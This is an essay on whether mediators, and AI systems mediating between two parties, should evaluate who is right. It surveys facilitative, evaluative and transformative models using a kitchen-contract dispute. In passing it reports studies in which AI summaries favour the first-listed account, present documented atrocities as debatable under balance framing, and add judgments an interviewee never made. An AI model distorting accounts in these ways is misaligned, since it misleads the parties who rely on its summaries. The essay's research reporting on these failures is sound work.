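# Should an AI mediating between two people ever evaluate who is right?

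## What a mediator does and three models of the job

In mediation, a neutral third person, the mediator, helps the people in a dispute (the parties) reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction* (Bush and Pope, 2002) reports that most mediators would say parties come to them to save time and money and to stay out of the legal system, and that nearly all hope for a fair result of some kind. Mediators have disagreed since the mid-1990s about whether they may also say who is right. AI systems that talk with both parties now raise the same question, since a chatbot can produce an opinion on almost any quarrel in seconds and either party can ask for one at any moment.

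Judges, arbitrators and mediators differ in their power to decide a dispute. A judge decides under authority from the state, and the loser must comply even if they did not want to be in court. An arbitrator also decides, but only because the parties agreed in advance, often in a clause of their contract, to accept the result. A mediator does not decide the dispute, and if the talks fail the parties can still go to court. They can also settle on grounds that a judge could not use, such as an apology or the wish to remain on speaking terms.

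People facing a lawsuit seem to like more than one of these arrangements. Welsh and Shestowsky's *Lawyers’ Client-Inclusive Negotiations* draws on a survey that Shestowsky ran among litigants in three American state courts before their cases had gone through any procedure. The survey described a mediator as someone with no power to decide, who helps both sides discuss their needs and look for terms they can both accept. Litigants placed both mediation and trial before a judge among their most preferred options, so people in a dispute do sometimes want a verdict.

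A mediation often starts before the parties meet, when the mediator may speak to each side to find out what they disagree about and explain how the day will go. *Transformative Mediation* (Bush and Folger, 2010) summarises the tasks that training materials usually give the mediator for the session itself: set ground rules, define the issues, draw up an agenda, generate options and, at the end, persuade the parties to accept terms. Many mediators would reject the last task. The parties normally begin in one room, where each gives their account. If they agree, someone writes down the terms; otherwise, the mediator may discuss with them what to do next.

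The mediator may separate the parties and meet each one alone, in what is called a caucus. The mediator usually promises not to repeat anything said there without permission, so a party can reveal things they would hide from the other side, such as weaknesses in their evidence or the lowest figure they would accept. After meeting both parties, the mediator may know better than either of them which deals are possible, but neither party can check what the mediator says about them in the other room. Welsh and Shestowsky report that in American civil cases, joint sessions have become less common and caucuses more common, lawyers often do most of the talking, and mediators often give their own assessment of the case.

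The example from here on is a small dispute over a kitchen. A contractor fitted it and claims $10,000, which the homeowner refuses to pay, saying the work is defective. The job also ran late, and the contractor blamed a supplier for holding up the cabinets. The homeowner believes this was a lie and that the crew was away on another job. The two disagree about money, workmanship and whether the contractor lied, and a mediator could take up any of these issues or leave it alone.

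### The facilitative and evaluative models

A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and gives no opinion on the dispute. Roberts (2007), a construction lawyer who criticizes the pure form of this model, explains its assumptions in *Mediating the Evaluative-Facilitative Debate*. On this view, poor communication prevents the parties from settling. They are intelligent, understand their own situation better than any outsider could, and can work out better terms than a mediator would invent. The mediator therefore needs skill in running a negotiation, but no special knowledge of the subject of the dispute or the relevant law. If the parties lack information, the mediator sends them to someone who has it.

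With the contractor and the homeowner, this mediator would mostly ask questions, such as "What would have to change in the kitchen before you felt the job was finished?" or "What does the unpaid bill do to your business this month?" The mediator might also ask each of them what they would have to prove in court, and how. Asking questions that make a party examine the weak points of their own position is called reality testing. If the homeowner asked, "Did they lie to me or not?", the mediator would decline to answer and might ask what the homeowner would have wanted to hear at the time. The mediator could also suggest that the two of them hire an independent builder to inspect the quality of the work. The mediation succeeds if the parties agree on terms that they worked out themselves and that meet the needs of both.

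An evaluative mediator also asks questions and carries offers, but assesses the dispute too. The mediator may say how strong each side's case is, predict what a court would do, or recommend terms. Roberts traces the model to the settlement conference, where the two sides discuss settling a lawsuit before trial, and attributes the model's popularity largely to court orders and referrals. The parties generally expect the mediator to have a legal background because they want to hear about their legal position.

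This mediator might tell the same two people: "A court would probably find that you owe for the kitchen, less the cost of fixing the defects. If that comes to $3,000, I'd expect an award of about $7,000. I doubt that anyone can prove what the contractor knew about the cabinets, and it may not change the figure much. I would settle at $7,000 and save you both the hearing." The mediator has interpreted the law, guessed about the evidence, forecast an award and recommended a settlement, but has not resolved the homeowner's accusation, because a court's award does not depend much on it.

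Success under the evaluative model can be measured in several ways. Bush and Folger describe evaluative mediators as steering parties towards outcomes that largely match their legal rights, which would make closeness to the law the test. A busy court might count settlements instead. Roberts rejects that count, at least for complex commercial cases, and says that a mediation succeeds when it gives decision-makers information they can use to reconsider their positions and make an "organized retreat" from them. By that measure, the evaluative mediator could succeed with the contractor and the homeowner without a settlement, provided each left with a more realistic idea of what a court would award. Facilitative mediators also value informed decisions, but they differ from Roberts over whether the information should come from the mediator.

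### Riskin's grid

The words "facilitative" and "evaluative" entered the field through Leonard Riskin, a law professor. Earlier attempts to classify mediation had produced no comprehensive scheme that people widely shared, and Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, offered a grid to fill the gap and to help people choose a mediator. One axis shows how widely the mediator defines the problem. At the narrow end lie the legal issues, and towards the broad end come business, personal, relational and community interests as well. The other axis shows the mediator's role, from facilitative to evaluative. Applied to the kitchen, the four boxes look like this:

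| | Narrow problem | Broad problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Facilitative role** | Asks each party how their claim would stand up in court and helps them to exchange figures | Asks what each party needs from the other, such as a finished kitchen, prompt payment or an explanation of the delay |
| **Evaluative role** | Predicts the award and proposes a sum | Proposes a package, such as repairs by a set date, payment in two parts and a written account of what happened with the cabinets |

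The two axes separate things that are easy to confuse. A mediator can explore the whole relationship without taking a view on it, or discuss only the $10,000 and tell both parties what the claim is worth. Riskin considered all four boxes legitimate and meant the grid to describe practice, not to recommend a style. But some readers replied that an evaluative mediator is not a mediator at all, and the field divided into camps. Clients made little use of the grid when choosing a mediator. Roberts attributes this to inexperience, since few people go through mediation often enough to know which type they want.

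In 2003 Riskin replaced "facilitative" with "elicitive" and "evaluative" with "directive", and introduced a new system of grids that allowed for mediators who change their approach during a session. The new terms describe some cases better than the old ones did. Suppose the mediator never states an opinion but asks the homeowner five times, in different ways, what proof there is of the lie. Under the old terms this is facilitative, because the mediator only asks questions. It is also plainly directive, since the homeowner will soon gather that the accusation is not worth pursuing. The older terms nevertheless remained in general use.

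### The transformative model

Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger's theory of transformative mediation, published in 1994, starts instead from the idea that the worst thing about a conflict is what it does to the people in it. Each party becomes confused, hesitant and unsure of their own judgement, a state Bush and Folger call weakness. Each also becomes suspicious and closed to the other person's point of view, which they call self-absorption. Each state makes the other worse. The weaker the homeowner feels, the more hostile they become; the contractor responds in kind, and the homeowner feels weaker still.

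The way out requires two changes that only the parties can make. Empowerment is a party's move from weakness to strength, as they become calmer, clearer and more able to decide. Recognition is a party's move from self-absorption to responsiveness, as they become more open to the other person and better able to understand them. Empowerment usually comes first, because people seldom reach out to an opponent while they feel unsteady. Parties often slip back before they make further progress. The mediator's task is to support these changes without forcing them. Bush and Folger warn that a mediator who tries to "get" a party to shift takes control away from that party, which defeats the purpose.

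In practice this means paying close attention to what the parties say. Bush and Pope reduce the method to listening, reflecting, summarising, checking in and letting go, and they list remarks that a mediator should notice. "What should I do?" shows that a party feels dependent and sees the mediator as the one who decides. "What do you expect from someone like that?" shows a low view of the other side. Bush and Pope treat the second remark as a point where the conversation could change direction, though another mediator might hear only venting.

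If the homeowner said of the contractor, "What do you expect from someone like that?", a transformative mediator might reply, "You feel that you didn't get the truth about the cabinets, and now it's hard to believe anything else you hear. Is that it?" The mediator attributes the belief to the homeowner without confirming or disputing it. If the homeowner then asked for a ruling, the mediator would leave the choice to the parties, perhaps by asking what they would like to talk about next. *Hallmarks of Transformative Mediation*, a web page listing ten habits of practice that Bush and Folger identified, includes the maxim "The parties know best" and explains it as a deliberate refusal to judge the parties' views and decisions. If the contractor eventually said, "I ought to have rung you that week," the mediator would count it as a gain whether or not anyone had mentioned a sum.

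A transformative mediator succeeds if the parties deal with each other more constructively and decide for themselves, whether or not they settle. Bush and Folger still expect parties to settle in most cases where acceptable terms exist, because people who think clearly and can listen to each other will probably find those terms.

Bush and Folger support their theory with a study in which people described conflict in metaphors, and almost all the negative ones expressed powerlessness or alienation from the other person. They also cite research on the United States Postal Service, which adopted their model for its employment disputes. Parties there named better interaction among their most important reasons for using mediation. This is fair evidence that conflict hurts in the way Bush and Folger describe, but weaker evidence that a contractor and a customer who may never meet again want help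 with their interaction more than they want a figure. Bush and Folger concede that parties seldom ask for such help explicitly and more often speak of "closure", and that some may simply want a quick settlement on good terms. They openly rest part of their case on the belief that people are by nature both independent and bound to others.

They accept that other models may be valid, but hold that a mediator can coherently practise only one at a time.

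### Lande's objection

John Lande, an emeritus professor of law, argues in *Real Mediation Systems to Help Parties and Mediators Achieve Their Goals* (2023) that the models misdescribe what mediators do, because each label groups acts with little in common. "Evaluative" covers assessing strengths and weaknesses, predicting a court's decision, proposing terms and urging the parties to settle, but a mediator could easily do one of these and refuse the rest. "Facilitative" is just as loose, covering both helping parties understand their interests and asking them pointed questions about a likely defeat in court.

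As evidence, Lande cites an American Bar Association task force's survey of 109 mediators and lawyers. Of the mediators, 66% thought it helpful in most cases to give their assessment of a case, including its strengths and weaknesses. Only 36% thought the same of predicting the court's decision, and 38% of recommending a specific settlement. Mediators therefore distinguish between acts that the word "evaluative" covers, but their opinions do not show what helps parties.

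Mediators also mix the models. When Lande polled participants in a webinar, 31 people described themselves in these terms, 58% as both facilitative and evaluative, 39% as facilitative, and 3% (one person) as evaluative. The sample was tiny and not random. Dwight Golann ran a better test by filming four experienced mediators working on the same simulated case. All of them moved between facilitative and evaluative interventions and became more evaluative as the session went on. Lande reports that mediators joke about a good mediation making the same shift between morning and afternoon.

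Mediators who don't state their opinions can still convey them through questions. In *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a 2021 Wolters Kluwer blog post, Lande argues that a reality-testing question usually implies an opinion, because nobody tests a view that they find realistic. A mediator who asks one party more of these questions than the other has implicitly taken a position. Golann's filmed mediators often conveyed their opinions with a frown, a pause or a raised eyebrow. An open assessment, by contrast, can help people decide well, especially if they have lawyers who can argue with it. Lande would therefore drop the models and work from a list of separate acts, such as asking questions, providing information, coaching, making proposals, predicting outcomes and applying pressure, and choose from it according to the people and the moment. Mediation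 Magazine's *Using Real Practice Systems Theory to Understand Mediation Clearly* adds that parties who hear "facilitative mediation" still do not know what the mediator is going to do.

In *Bush's and Lande's Differing Perspectives of Mediation Theory*, Lande recounts that Bush defended models based on values in an article that prompted Lande's own in the same journal. They disagree partly because they are discussing different things. Lande is discussing conduct, and he has good evidence that mediators do not stay inside one model and that the labels are a poor guide to what they will say next. Bush and Folger are discussing purpose, and mediators' mixing of methods does not show that the purposes are compatible. A mediator who has told the homeowner to accept $7,000 can go back to listening patiently, but cannot claim to have left the homeowner's deliberation alone. The models remain useful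 as accounts of what a mediator is for, but judging whether a particular remark is acceptable requires looking at the remark itself.

### Three positions for an AI

An AI system can enter the kitchen dispute at different points, and its position determines whether it is mediating at all.

The AI can join a shared conversation, which resembles the joint session. The contractor and the homeowner write in the same thread, and each reads everything the AI and the other party write. If the AI misstates the contractor's account, the contractor sees the mistake and can correct it at once. The AI can't show an opinion through facial expressions, but it still chooses which claims to repeat in a summary, in what order and in whose words, and whom to question first. Lande's point about questions applies fully to the AI.

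The AI can also talk privately with each party, as a human mediator does in caucus. In these conversations it may learn that the contractor would take $6,500 and the homeowner would pay $7,500, and it may carry offers between them or draft terms for both. Each party sees only half of the exchange, so the homeowner cannot tell whether the AI has described the defects to the contractor fairly or is giving both of them the same forecast. A system may also combine the two arrangements by opening a private channel during a shared conversation.

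Finally, an AI can advise one party alone. Suppose the homeowner describes the dispute to a chatbot and asks who is right. The contractor has not agreed to this, may never learn of it and has no chance to answer. Even if its reply is balanced, the AI is advising the homeowner, as a friend or lawyer would, and not mediating. It mediates only when it works with both parties, in a shared thread or through private channels. If the AI tells the homeowner alone that "the contractor probably lied", it is relying on one person's account. In a shared thread, the contractor could read that opinion and respond with the supplier's email about the cabinets.

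## What counts as evaluating who is right

In a shared thread with the contractor and the homeowner, an AI could tell them what a court would probably award, or that the contractor is a liar. Lande would replace the label "evaluative" with a list of separate acts because of differences like this.

### A scale of acts

Stark (1997), in *The Ethics of Mediation Evaluation*, describes a scale that Margaret Shaw prepared for a 1996 meeting of an ethics commission. It starts with asking about a party's evidence, moves to giving opinions on parts of the case and then on the whole case, and ends with predicting the court's decision and proposing a settlement. The longer version below also includes giving legal information, correcting facts, pressing the parties and giving an outright verdict.

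| Act | What the AI might say to both parties | What the AI has claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Reality testing | "What would each of you show a judge about the state of the doors?" | Nothing outright, though the question may point to a gap in the evidence |
| Giving general legal information | "Courts can often reduce a builder's bill by the cost of repairing defects." | That a rule exists |
| Correcting a false statement of fact | "You said the cabinets came in March, but the delivery note you both have is dated 12 April." | That one statement does not match the record |
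| Assessing strengths and weaknesses | "The photographs support the complaint about the doors. Nothing here shows that the contractor lied." | That some claims have better support than others |
| Predicting a court's decision | "I think a court would probably award about $7,000." | What someone with the power to decide would do |
| Suggesting options | "You could agree on a lower price, or the contractor could rehang the doors first." | That these terms are possible |
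| Recommending terms | "I suggest that you settle at $7,000, payable within two weeks." | That these terms are worth accepting |
| Pressing | "You'll regret turning this down. Agree tonight, before the costs eat up the money." | That the parties should accept now |
| Declaring one party right or to blame | "The homeowner is right. The contractor did poor work and lied about the delay." | That one party has won the argument |

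The order is rough because the acts vary both in how much the AI says about who has the better case and in how hard it pushes the parties towards a particular result. Suggesting that the contractor rehang the doors does little of either. When the AI presses the parties to settle, it may say nothing about the merits, since it could be urging settlement only because hearings are expensive. A prediction and a recommendation can also differ on the same facts. The AI might expect an award of $7,000 and still recommend taking $6,000 tomorrow. Riskin's grid puts both predicting and recommending at the evaluative end of one axis, although researchers have separately measured the effects of evaluating the merits and recommending a settlement.

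Designers of AI mediators also sometimes group these acts together. *ProMediate* (2025), which tests AI agents in negotiations among several people, uses a prompt that describes evaluative mediation as offering opinions or predictions, pointing out weaknesses and suggesting terms. A developer who wanted an AI to predict awards but never recommend a settlement would need a more specific prompt.

Professional rules differ on how far along the scale a mediator may go. *Cracking the Code* (Blakey, 2020) examines six codes of practice for family mediators in England and Wales. Under the Family Mediation Council's code, a mediator may tell the parties, if they consent, that a court might not approve the terms they are considering. The College of Mediators forbids its members to predict court outcomes but also tells them to test whether proposals fall within legal limits, which they can hardly do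 without some idea of what a court would accept. Blakey calls this "evaluation by facilitative proxy", meaning that the mediator assesses the proposal but presents the result as neutral help. Florida's rules are more permissive and allow most of the scale short of pressing. According to *The Proper Use of Opinions by Certified Mediators* (Daily Business Review, 2020), they forbid only opinions intended to coerce or unduly influence the parties, decide the dispute or direct its resolution.

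Similar acts can also be hard to tell apart in conversation. Stark, a law professor who ran a mediation clinic, imagines a tenant suing her landlord for $450 that he kept from her deposit to replace damaged tiles. Two student mediators meet with her without the landlord. One explains that the landlord has the burden of persuasion, so the tenant should win on the tiles if the magistrate cannot decide whom to believe. The tenant concludes that she should accept nothing less than $450. The student asks whether she really thinks she runs no risk, and the tenant asks what they are trying to tell her. A student soon suggests a figure of about $250.

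Stark considers the remark about the burden of persuasion to be advice already, because the student chose it for this tenant's case. Like Lande, Stark thinks that pointed questions often imply an opinion, and concludes that whether a remark is ethical should not depend on how explicit it is. But explicitness still affects how much the tenant must work out for herself. After hearing the rule, she still has to decide what her claim is worth, while the $250 gives her a number to accept or refuse.

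### Four senses of "right"

"The homeowner is right" could mean that the contractor lied, that the homeowner owes less than $10,000, that the contractor behaved badly by not ringing about the delay, or that oak doors would have looked better than white ones. These are claims about fact, law, morals and preference, and you would refute each one in a different way.

A delivery note, a photograph or the supplier's email can refute a claim of fact. There may not be enough evidence to settle the claim, as will probably happen with what the contractor knew about the cabinets, but the claim is still either true or false, and the AI could get it wrong.

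A legal evaluation fails if the AI misreads the contract, applies the law of the wrong place or misses a relevant rule. Predictions need a different check, because if the AI gives the contractor a 70% chance of winning and the contractor loses, the forecast may still have been good. Only a long record can show whether claims the AI rates at 70% succeed about 70% of the time. Some legal questions also have no single answer in advance. For example, Stark's students warn the tenant that magistrates differ over what counts as reasonable wear and tear.

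No document can show that the contractor ought to have rung, but a moral evaluation can still go wrong in ways that both parties would recognise. It may rest on a false belief, if the contractor did ring and the homeowner missed the call, or it may ignore something important, such as an emergency that week. The AI may also hold the two people to different standards, which could be tested by giving it the same dispute with the roles swapped. A reasonable person might still reject an evaluation that passes all these checks, and philosophers disagree about whether one of them, the AI or that person, must then be mistaken.

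If two people disagree about whether their doors should be oak or white, neither is right. The AI can misunderstand what one of them prefers, and that person can correct it, but the AI would be mistaken to rule that either taste is better.

People rarely say which sense they mean. "This kitchen is a disgrace" could be about the hinges, the contract, the contractor's manners or the colour. An AI asked "Who's right?" should therefore find out what the question means before deciding whether to answer.

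### Can a mediator avoid evaluating?

Some writers doubt that a mediator could avoid evaluating altogether. *What Mediators Do With Words* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2020) cites communication research for the point that nobody can discuss everything at once, so mediators constantly choose what to highlight and what to leave in the background. One party has to speak first, and every summary leaves something out. If the AI asks the homeowner to give up the demand for an apology but never asks the contractor to reduce the bill, it has treated the homeowner's demand as the unreasonable one.

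*Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989) describes a mediator doing something similar. The study draws on 45 recorded sessions from British divorce cases and closely analyses about 13 minutes of one. The couple, Paul and Hazel, owned two houses. Paul wanted to sell both so that each could buy a new home, while Hazel wanted to stay in the family home with the children. The mediator never said that Hazel was right, but she twice suggested that Paul take the second house, which the couple rented out. She never explored a sale, and she implied that his children would lose their home if the houses were sold. Greatbatch and Dingwall call this technique selective facilitation and report that it recurred in their sample, although they do not claim that Paul and Hazel would otherwise have reached a different result.

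Smaller choices of wording can also suggest who is right. In *Disputing Neutrality*, Garcia, Vise and Whitaker (2002) analysed a videotaped small-claims session in which Sheila said she had lent Doreen $250 and a CD player, and Doreen denied having either. The mediator asked Sheila, "What's been going on?" but invited Doreen to "respond", as though Doreen had to defend herself. The mediator also introduced Doreen's denial with "So you're saying", which Garcia and colleagues read as a sign of doubt. They connect this with earlier research by Cobb and Rifkin, who found that the first speaker tends to set the moral terms of the discussion and that mediators unwittingly help them do so.

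AI systems may also give the first speaker an advantage. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible article orders. The overviews scored as more similar in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest, as position explained roughly 4% to 7% of the variation, and it was not significant on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

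Other studies differ on how far this extends. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent effect of order when two models summarised 500 or 1,000 comments. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found an effect in summaries of debates, and reduced it by having the models summarise in stages. Two parties' accounts are more like Ma's three articles than like a thousand comments, so a mediating AI has reason to check whether its summary changes when the other party's account comes first.

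An AI mediator may be designed to judge the people it mediates between. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) divides the handling of online quarrels into two tasks. In "judgment", the model identifies unfair claims and assesses how fair each person's arguments are. In "steering", it writes a message to calm both people down, which can draw on that assessment. Such a system could form a view of both people and then send a message that blames neither.

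Irvine (2017), in *Who are we helping?*, accepts that a mediator who is present has an influence, through what they say and what they leave unsaid. But the fact that mediators judge anyway doesn't necessarily mean they may as well announce who is right.

This does not follow. Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, argues that a mediator must be neutral about the outcome, and can be. By Stulberg's earlier definition, which Stark quotes, a neutral mediator does not personally prefer one outcome to another and helps the parties reach terms they accept, even terms the mediator dislikes. A mediator can meet that standard and still decide who speaks first. Greatbatch and Dingwall likewise distinguish selective facilitation from the ordinary work of keeping a conversation orderly. Paul and Hazel's mediator had to put the options in some order, but she could have spent as long on the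 sale as on dividing the houses.

An implicit judgment is also easier to correct than an announced verdict. Irvine says that mediators should offer their contributions tentatively, so that the parties can change or reject them, and does not count such contributions as evaluation. If the AI's summary dwells too long on the defects, the contractor can add what is missing and the conversation continues. But if the AI says that the contractor is to blame, the homeowner can quote it for the rest of the dispute, and the contractor has little reason to stay.

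Gormly (2011), in *Evaluative Mediation*, makes a related distinction for private sessions. It may be acceptable for a mediator to tell a party who asks that they are unlikely to succeed, but not to say "Right is on your side", because that party would then believe they had an ally. The distinction disappears in a shared thread, because telling the contractor they are unlikely to succeed also tells the homeowner that their own chances are good.

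An announced verdict has the advantage that the loser knows what to dispute. Paul and Hazel's mediator could have answered any complaint by saying that she had only summarised Paul's position or mentioned a possibility. Doreen did complain that her mediator had spoken about Sheila's stress but not hers, and had given Sheila two turns to talk. The mediator denied taking sides, they argued, and the session ended. In the exchanges that Garcia and colleagues report, Doreen did not mention "So you're saying". People can feel that a mediator favours one side without being able to identify every cause.

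Omissions are the hardest form of evaluation to contest. In Stark's example, a landlord returned part of a deposit four days late, which gave the tenant perhaps a 10% chance of double damages. Stark suspects that most mediators would not tell the tenant about this chance, since it would raise her demands, but might well tell the landlord, since it would make him more willing to settle. The tenant cannot object to the omission if she has never heard of the double-damages rule.

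In a shared thread, both parties can at least correct what the AI writes. The AI can also attribute disputed claims to the person who made them. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) tested this on Romanian and Turkish accounts of a historical battle. When asked simply for a neutral summary, the model often picked one side's version and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When told to preserve the conflict, it attributed the claims to their sources and scored 1.00. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test covered a single event and one of its two scores rewarded exactly what the instructions asked for. Doreen's experience also suggests that attribution is fair only if the AI uses it for both parties. "The homeowner *says* the doors are crooked, but the contractor finished on 3 June" favours the contractor because it presents only the homeowner's account as a claim.

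### Three test cases

A couple are quarrelling over housework. One says, "I do everything," and wants clean dishes before bed. The other thinks that they share the work and that the dishes can wait until morning. How many hours each puts in is a matter of fact, which they could estimate by keeping a diary for two weeks. When to wash up is mostly a matter of preference, and the law has little bearing on the quarrel.

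An AI could suggest the diary or alternate nights without evaluating anyone. It would go too far if it called the evening rule "unreasonable", because that treats a preference as a fault. It could also say too little. Suppose both people work full-time, and the diary shows that one does 20 hours of housework a week and the other does five. That division may well be unfair, and saying "You just have different standards" would favour the person doing five. The AI needs to know some of the facts before it can tell whether the disagreement is about morals or preference.

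In the second case, the homeowner says that the written contract promised the kitchen by 1 May. Both parties have uploaded the contract, which gives 1 May as an "estimated completion date". The AI should quote the phrase to both of them. Fact-checking is an ordinary part of mediation, and *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) cites a catalogue of 30 kinds of mediator remark that includes it. The correction helps the contractor, but staying silent would help the homeowner by leaving a false claim uncorrected. If the homeowner produces a signed amendment with a fixed date, the AI should withdraw the correction. Whether an estimate still obliged the contractor to finish within a reasonable time is a legal question, and answering it would be a merits evaluation.

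The homeowner might object that a neutral AI should call the date "disputed". *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) found that models commonly treat well-documented facts as one side of an argument when users frame the request as a matter of balance. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary that presented the Srebrenica genocide as something scholars still debate. An AI that called the completion date disputed would be making the same mistake, though about a far less serious matter.

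In the last case, a brother has moved in with his elderly father and thinks his sister should pay half the cost of care. She says their father was cruel to her and she owes him nothing. The AI can help them work out the cost and tell them whether the law where they live requires adult children to support a parent, as it does in some places. Neither answer settles what she morally owes her father. The AI could ask the brother what he would owe a father who had treated him that way, which tests his position without ruling on it. If it told the sister, "You do owe him something," she could not refute it with a document, as the contractor could with the completion date, and would have only her own judgment to set against the AI's.

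Even a summary can add a judgment. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) describes a Black interviewee who recalled having few positive interactions with white people while growing up. An AI summary turned this into "hatred for white people". If the sister says she grew up afraid of her father, summarizing this as "She resents him" adds a judgment she has not made.

Some moral questions are much less open. If the siblings discovered that a carer had been stealing from their father, hardly anyone would doubt that the theft was wrong, and an AI that called it a difference of values would misdescribe what happened.

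## Does an evaluation take the decision away from the parties?

If an AI tells the contractor and the homeowner that a court would probably award $7,000, both can still ignore the forecast. Some mediators think the forecast is still harmful. Kovach and Love (1996), in *"Evaluative" Mediation Is An Oxymoron*, argued that assessing claims, predicting judgments and pushing a settlement are inconsistent with a mediator's role.

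### The argument against all evaluation

Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love, both law professors, did not number their steps, but with a point from Love's later work their argument comes to this:

1. The parties should decide the outcome themselves.
2. A mediator's opinion carries more weight with them than the reasons for it deserve.
3. The party whom the opinion goes against stops trusting the mediator.
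4. An evaluation therefore defeats mediation, because the parties either defer to the mediator or stop negotiating.

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that the parties should decide. In *Mapping Mediation*, Love and Kovach (1998) treated self-determination as the primary value of mediation, and most of their opponents agree. In *The Top Ten Reasons Why Mediators Should Not Evaluate*, Love (1997) warned that a mediator's opinions "carry enormous weight" and that little protects the parties from a badly informed one. A mediator might, for example, tell someone to buy a carpet so that the neighbour hears less noise, or say that a party has no standing to sue.

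Kovach and Love illustrate the problem of trust with a compulsory mediation between a shipping company and a union in which millions of dollars were at stake. The mediator, a federal magistrate, told the company in front of the union that it had no chance of winning on appeal. The union stopped making concessions, and the company's general counsel left in disgust. The company later won outright in court, after several more years and hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees.

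This is only one case, and it is a convenient example because the magistrate turned out to be wrong. It also fits some of the premises better than others. The general counsel gave the opinion no weight and kept full control of the company's decision. The union liked the opinion, and seems to have believed it and seen no reason to bargain. An opinion can therefore sway the party it favours and drive away the other, ending the talks even though the mediator has overruled no one.

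Kovach and Love add that when people expect an opinion from the mediator, they start trying to persuade the mediator before they hear it. If the contractor and the homeowner expect the AI to rule, each will write to persuade it, and the contractor is unlikely to admit in that thread that the doors could hang better. Kovach and Love do want parties to test their own positions and get expert opinions, but from someone other than the mediator.

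Transformative mediators also object to evaluation because, in Bush and Folger's theory, conflict leaves people unsure of themselves and closed to each other, and a verdict makes both problems worse. A homeowner told they would lose trusts their own judgement less, and a contractor told they would win has no reason to wonder how the delay looked to the homeowner. Stark reports that Bush went as far as proposing an ethical standard that would stop mediators from giving legal information even when a party asked for it and the mediator was qualified to answer.

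### Deciding without knowing the law

Stark also puts self-determination first but reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that self-determination without knowledge "is not deserving of the name." Doctors and lawyers must tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before choosing, and Stark sees no reason why a party to a mediation should have less information.

The students steered Stark's tenant towards $250. Her chance of double damages was slim only because she had not asked for them. She could withdraw her claim, pay $30 to file a new one and wait six to eight weeks, and the court strictly enforced double damages when a tenant claimed them properly. The new claim could be worth $1,350 instead of $450. If she had accepted $250 without hearing any of this, she would have made the decision herself, but without knowing that she could claim double damages.

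Kovach and Love would send her to a lawyer. Stark calls that ideal "a cruel illusion" for many people, and a lawyer's fee could easily use up a $450 claim. A magistrate was waiting a few rooms away to apply the law if the talks failed. The advice suits the kitchen dispute better, since two people arguing over $10,000 can perhaps each afford an hour of a lawyer's time.

Stark's argument supports giving parties information more than it supports giving them opinions. The tenant needed to know the rule and how to use it, but did not obviously need a stranger's view that $250 was fair. Stark also concedes that in practice evaluation often informs people badly. Mediators want to settle cases, so they tend to give what Stark calls "stunted" advice, which covers the weak points of a party's case and leaves out ways to strengthen it. Stark would require a mediator who evaluates to give both parties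 the same information and to answer their questions honestly, even when the answers make a settlement less likely. He doubts that he would always have the courage to follow this rule.

The transformative objection holds in part. The tenant is confused after the students' hints and much clearer after their supervisor explains the law. Stark invented the scene, so it proves nothing, but people who do not know the rules have good reason to feel unsure of themselves, and a straight answer may help them more than another reflection of their feelings. The objection is stronger when it comes to recognition, because the tenant leaves the conversation understanding the landlord no better. The supervisor also tells her that she might bring a separate complaint of sexual harassment, which gives her more to use against him. Knowing the law makes her better able to decide, but it probably also makes her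 less inclined to listen to him.

### Asking for an opinion and refusing it

An opinion is not objectionable merely because it carries weight. If an independent builder reports that the hinges are sound, the homeowner will probably accept this without being able to check it, and would be sensible to do so. Stark adds that people usually arrive too confident in their own case, even when they have lawyers, and that a neutral person's reaction can correct this. A party can ask for an opinion, hear it and reject it, as the shipping company's general counsel did, but not everyone is in a position to reject one.

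*The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (Welsh, 2001) describes a mediator who pressed two parents to settle. In 1995 a police officer in Bellaire, Texas, shot and killed the 17-year-old son of Noel and Rebecca Allen, and the parents sued. Three years later they spent a Saturday in mediation, from 10:30 a.m. to 6:45 p.m. According to their lawyer, the mediator told them perhaps 40 times that they had "zero chance" and that the case would destroy their family. They agreed to an offer, changed their minds before signing, and signed after the mediator had pressed them for another hour and a half. At about 11 that night they called their lawyer to withdraw.

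Rebecca Allen told the federal judge that the Allens had settled out of fear. The mediator testified that he thought their chance of winning was very slim and that he knew of no case with similar facts in which the appeal court had ruled for the family. He said he had a duty to point out the risk. The judge wrote that bullying was unacceptable in a mediator, but he criticized the Allens more strongly, calling their attempt to withdraw a "frontal attack on the mediation process". He did not rule on whether the agreement was binding. A state court later enforced it, though the Allens had not argued coercion there.

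Accuracy cannot be the test of whether a party has decided freely, since the magistrate in Florida was wrong and did not get his way, while the Allens' mediator may well have been right about the law and did. Most of what the Allens' lawyer described was pressure: the repetition, the long day, the "take it or leave it" and the talk of a ruined family. But the assessment gave that pressure its force, because "this will destroy your family" is far more frightening from someone who has just said that you cannot win. A rule that allows assessments and forbids pressure makes sense in principle, but a mediator can still slide from one to the other in an afternoon.

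Welsh explains the judge's reaction by a change in what courts mean by self-determination. When the modern mediation movement began in the 1970s, its advocates expected four things of the parties:

- to take a direct part in the discussion
- to choose the standards by which to judge a solution
- to invent the options
- to control the final decision

Courts then adopted mediation to save time and money, and when few people volunteered, many courts made it compulsory. Lawyers came to do most of the talking, supply the legal standards and draw up the options. The parties still made the final decision, and Welsh compares them to consumers choosing from what their lawyers offer.

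By that thinner standard, an evaluation leaves the decision with the parties as long as they can still say no. When people complained that a judge had coerced them in a settlement conference, courts generally rejected the complaint unless the judge had made outright threats or imposed penalties. Welsh expects courts to be as lenient with mediators, and would instead give parties three days to withdraw from any mediated settlement, with no option to waive the period. That would have been long enough for the Allens, who changed their minds within a few hours.

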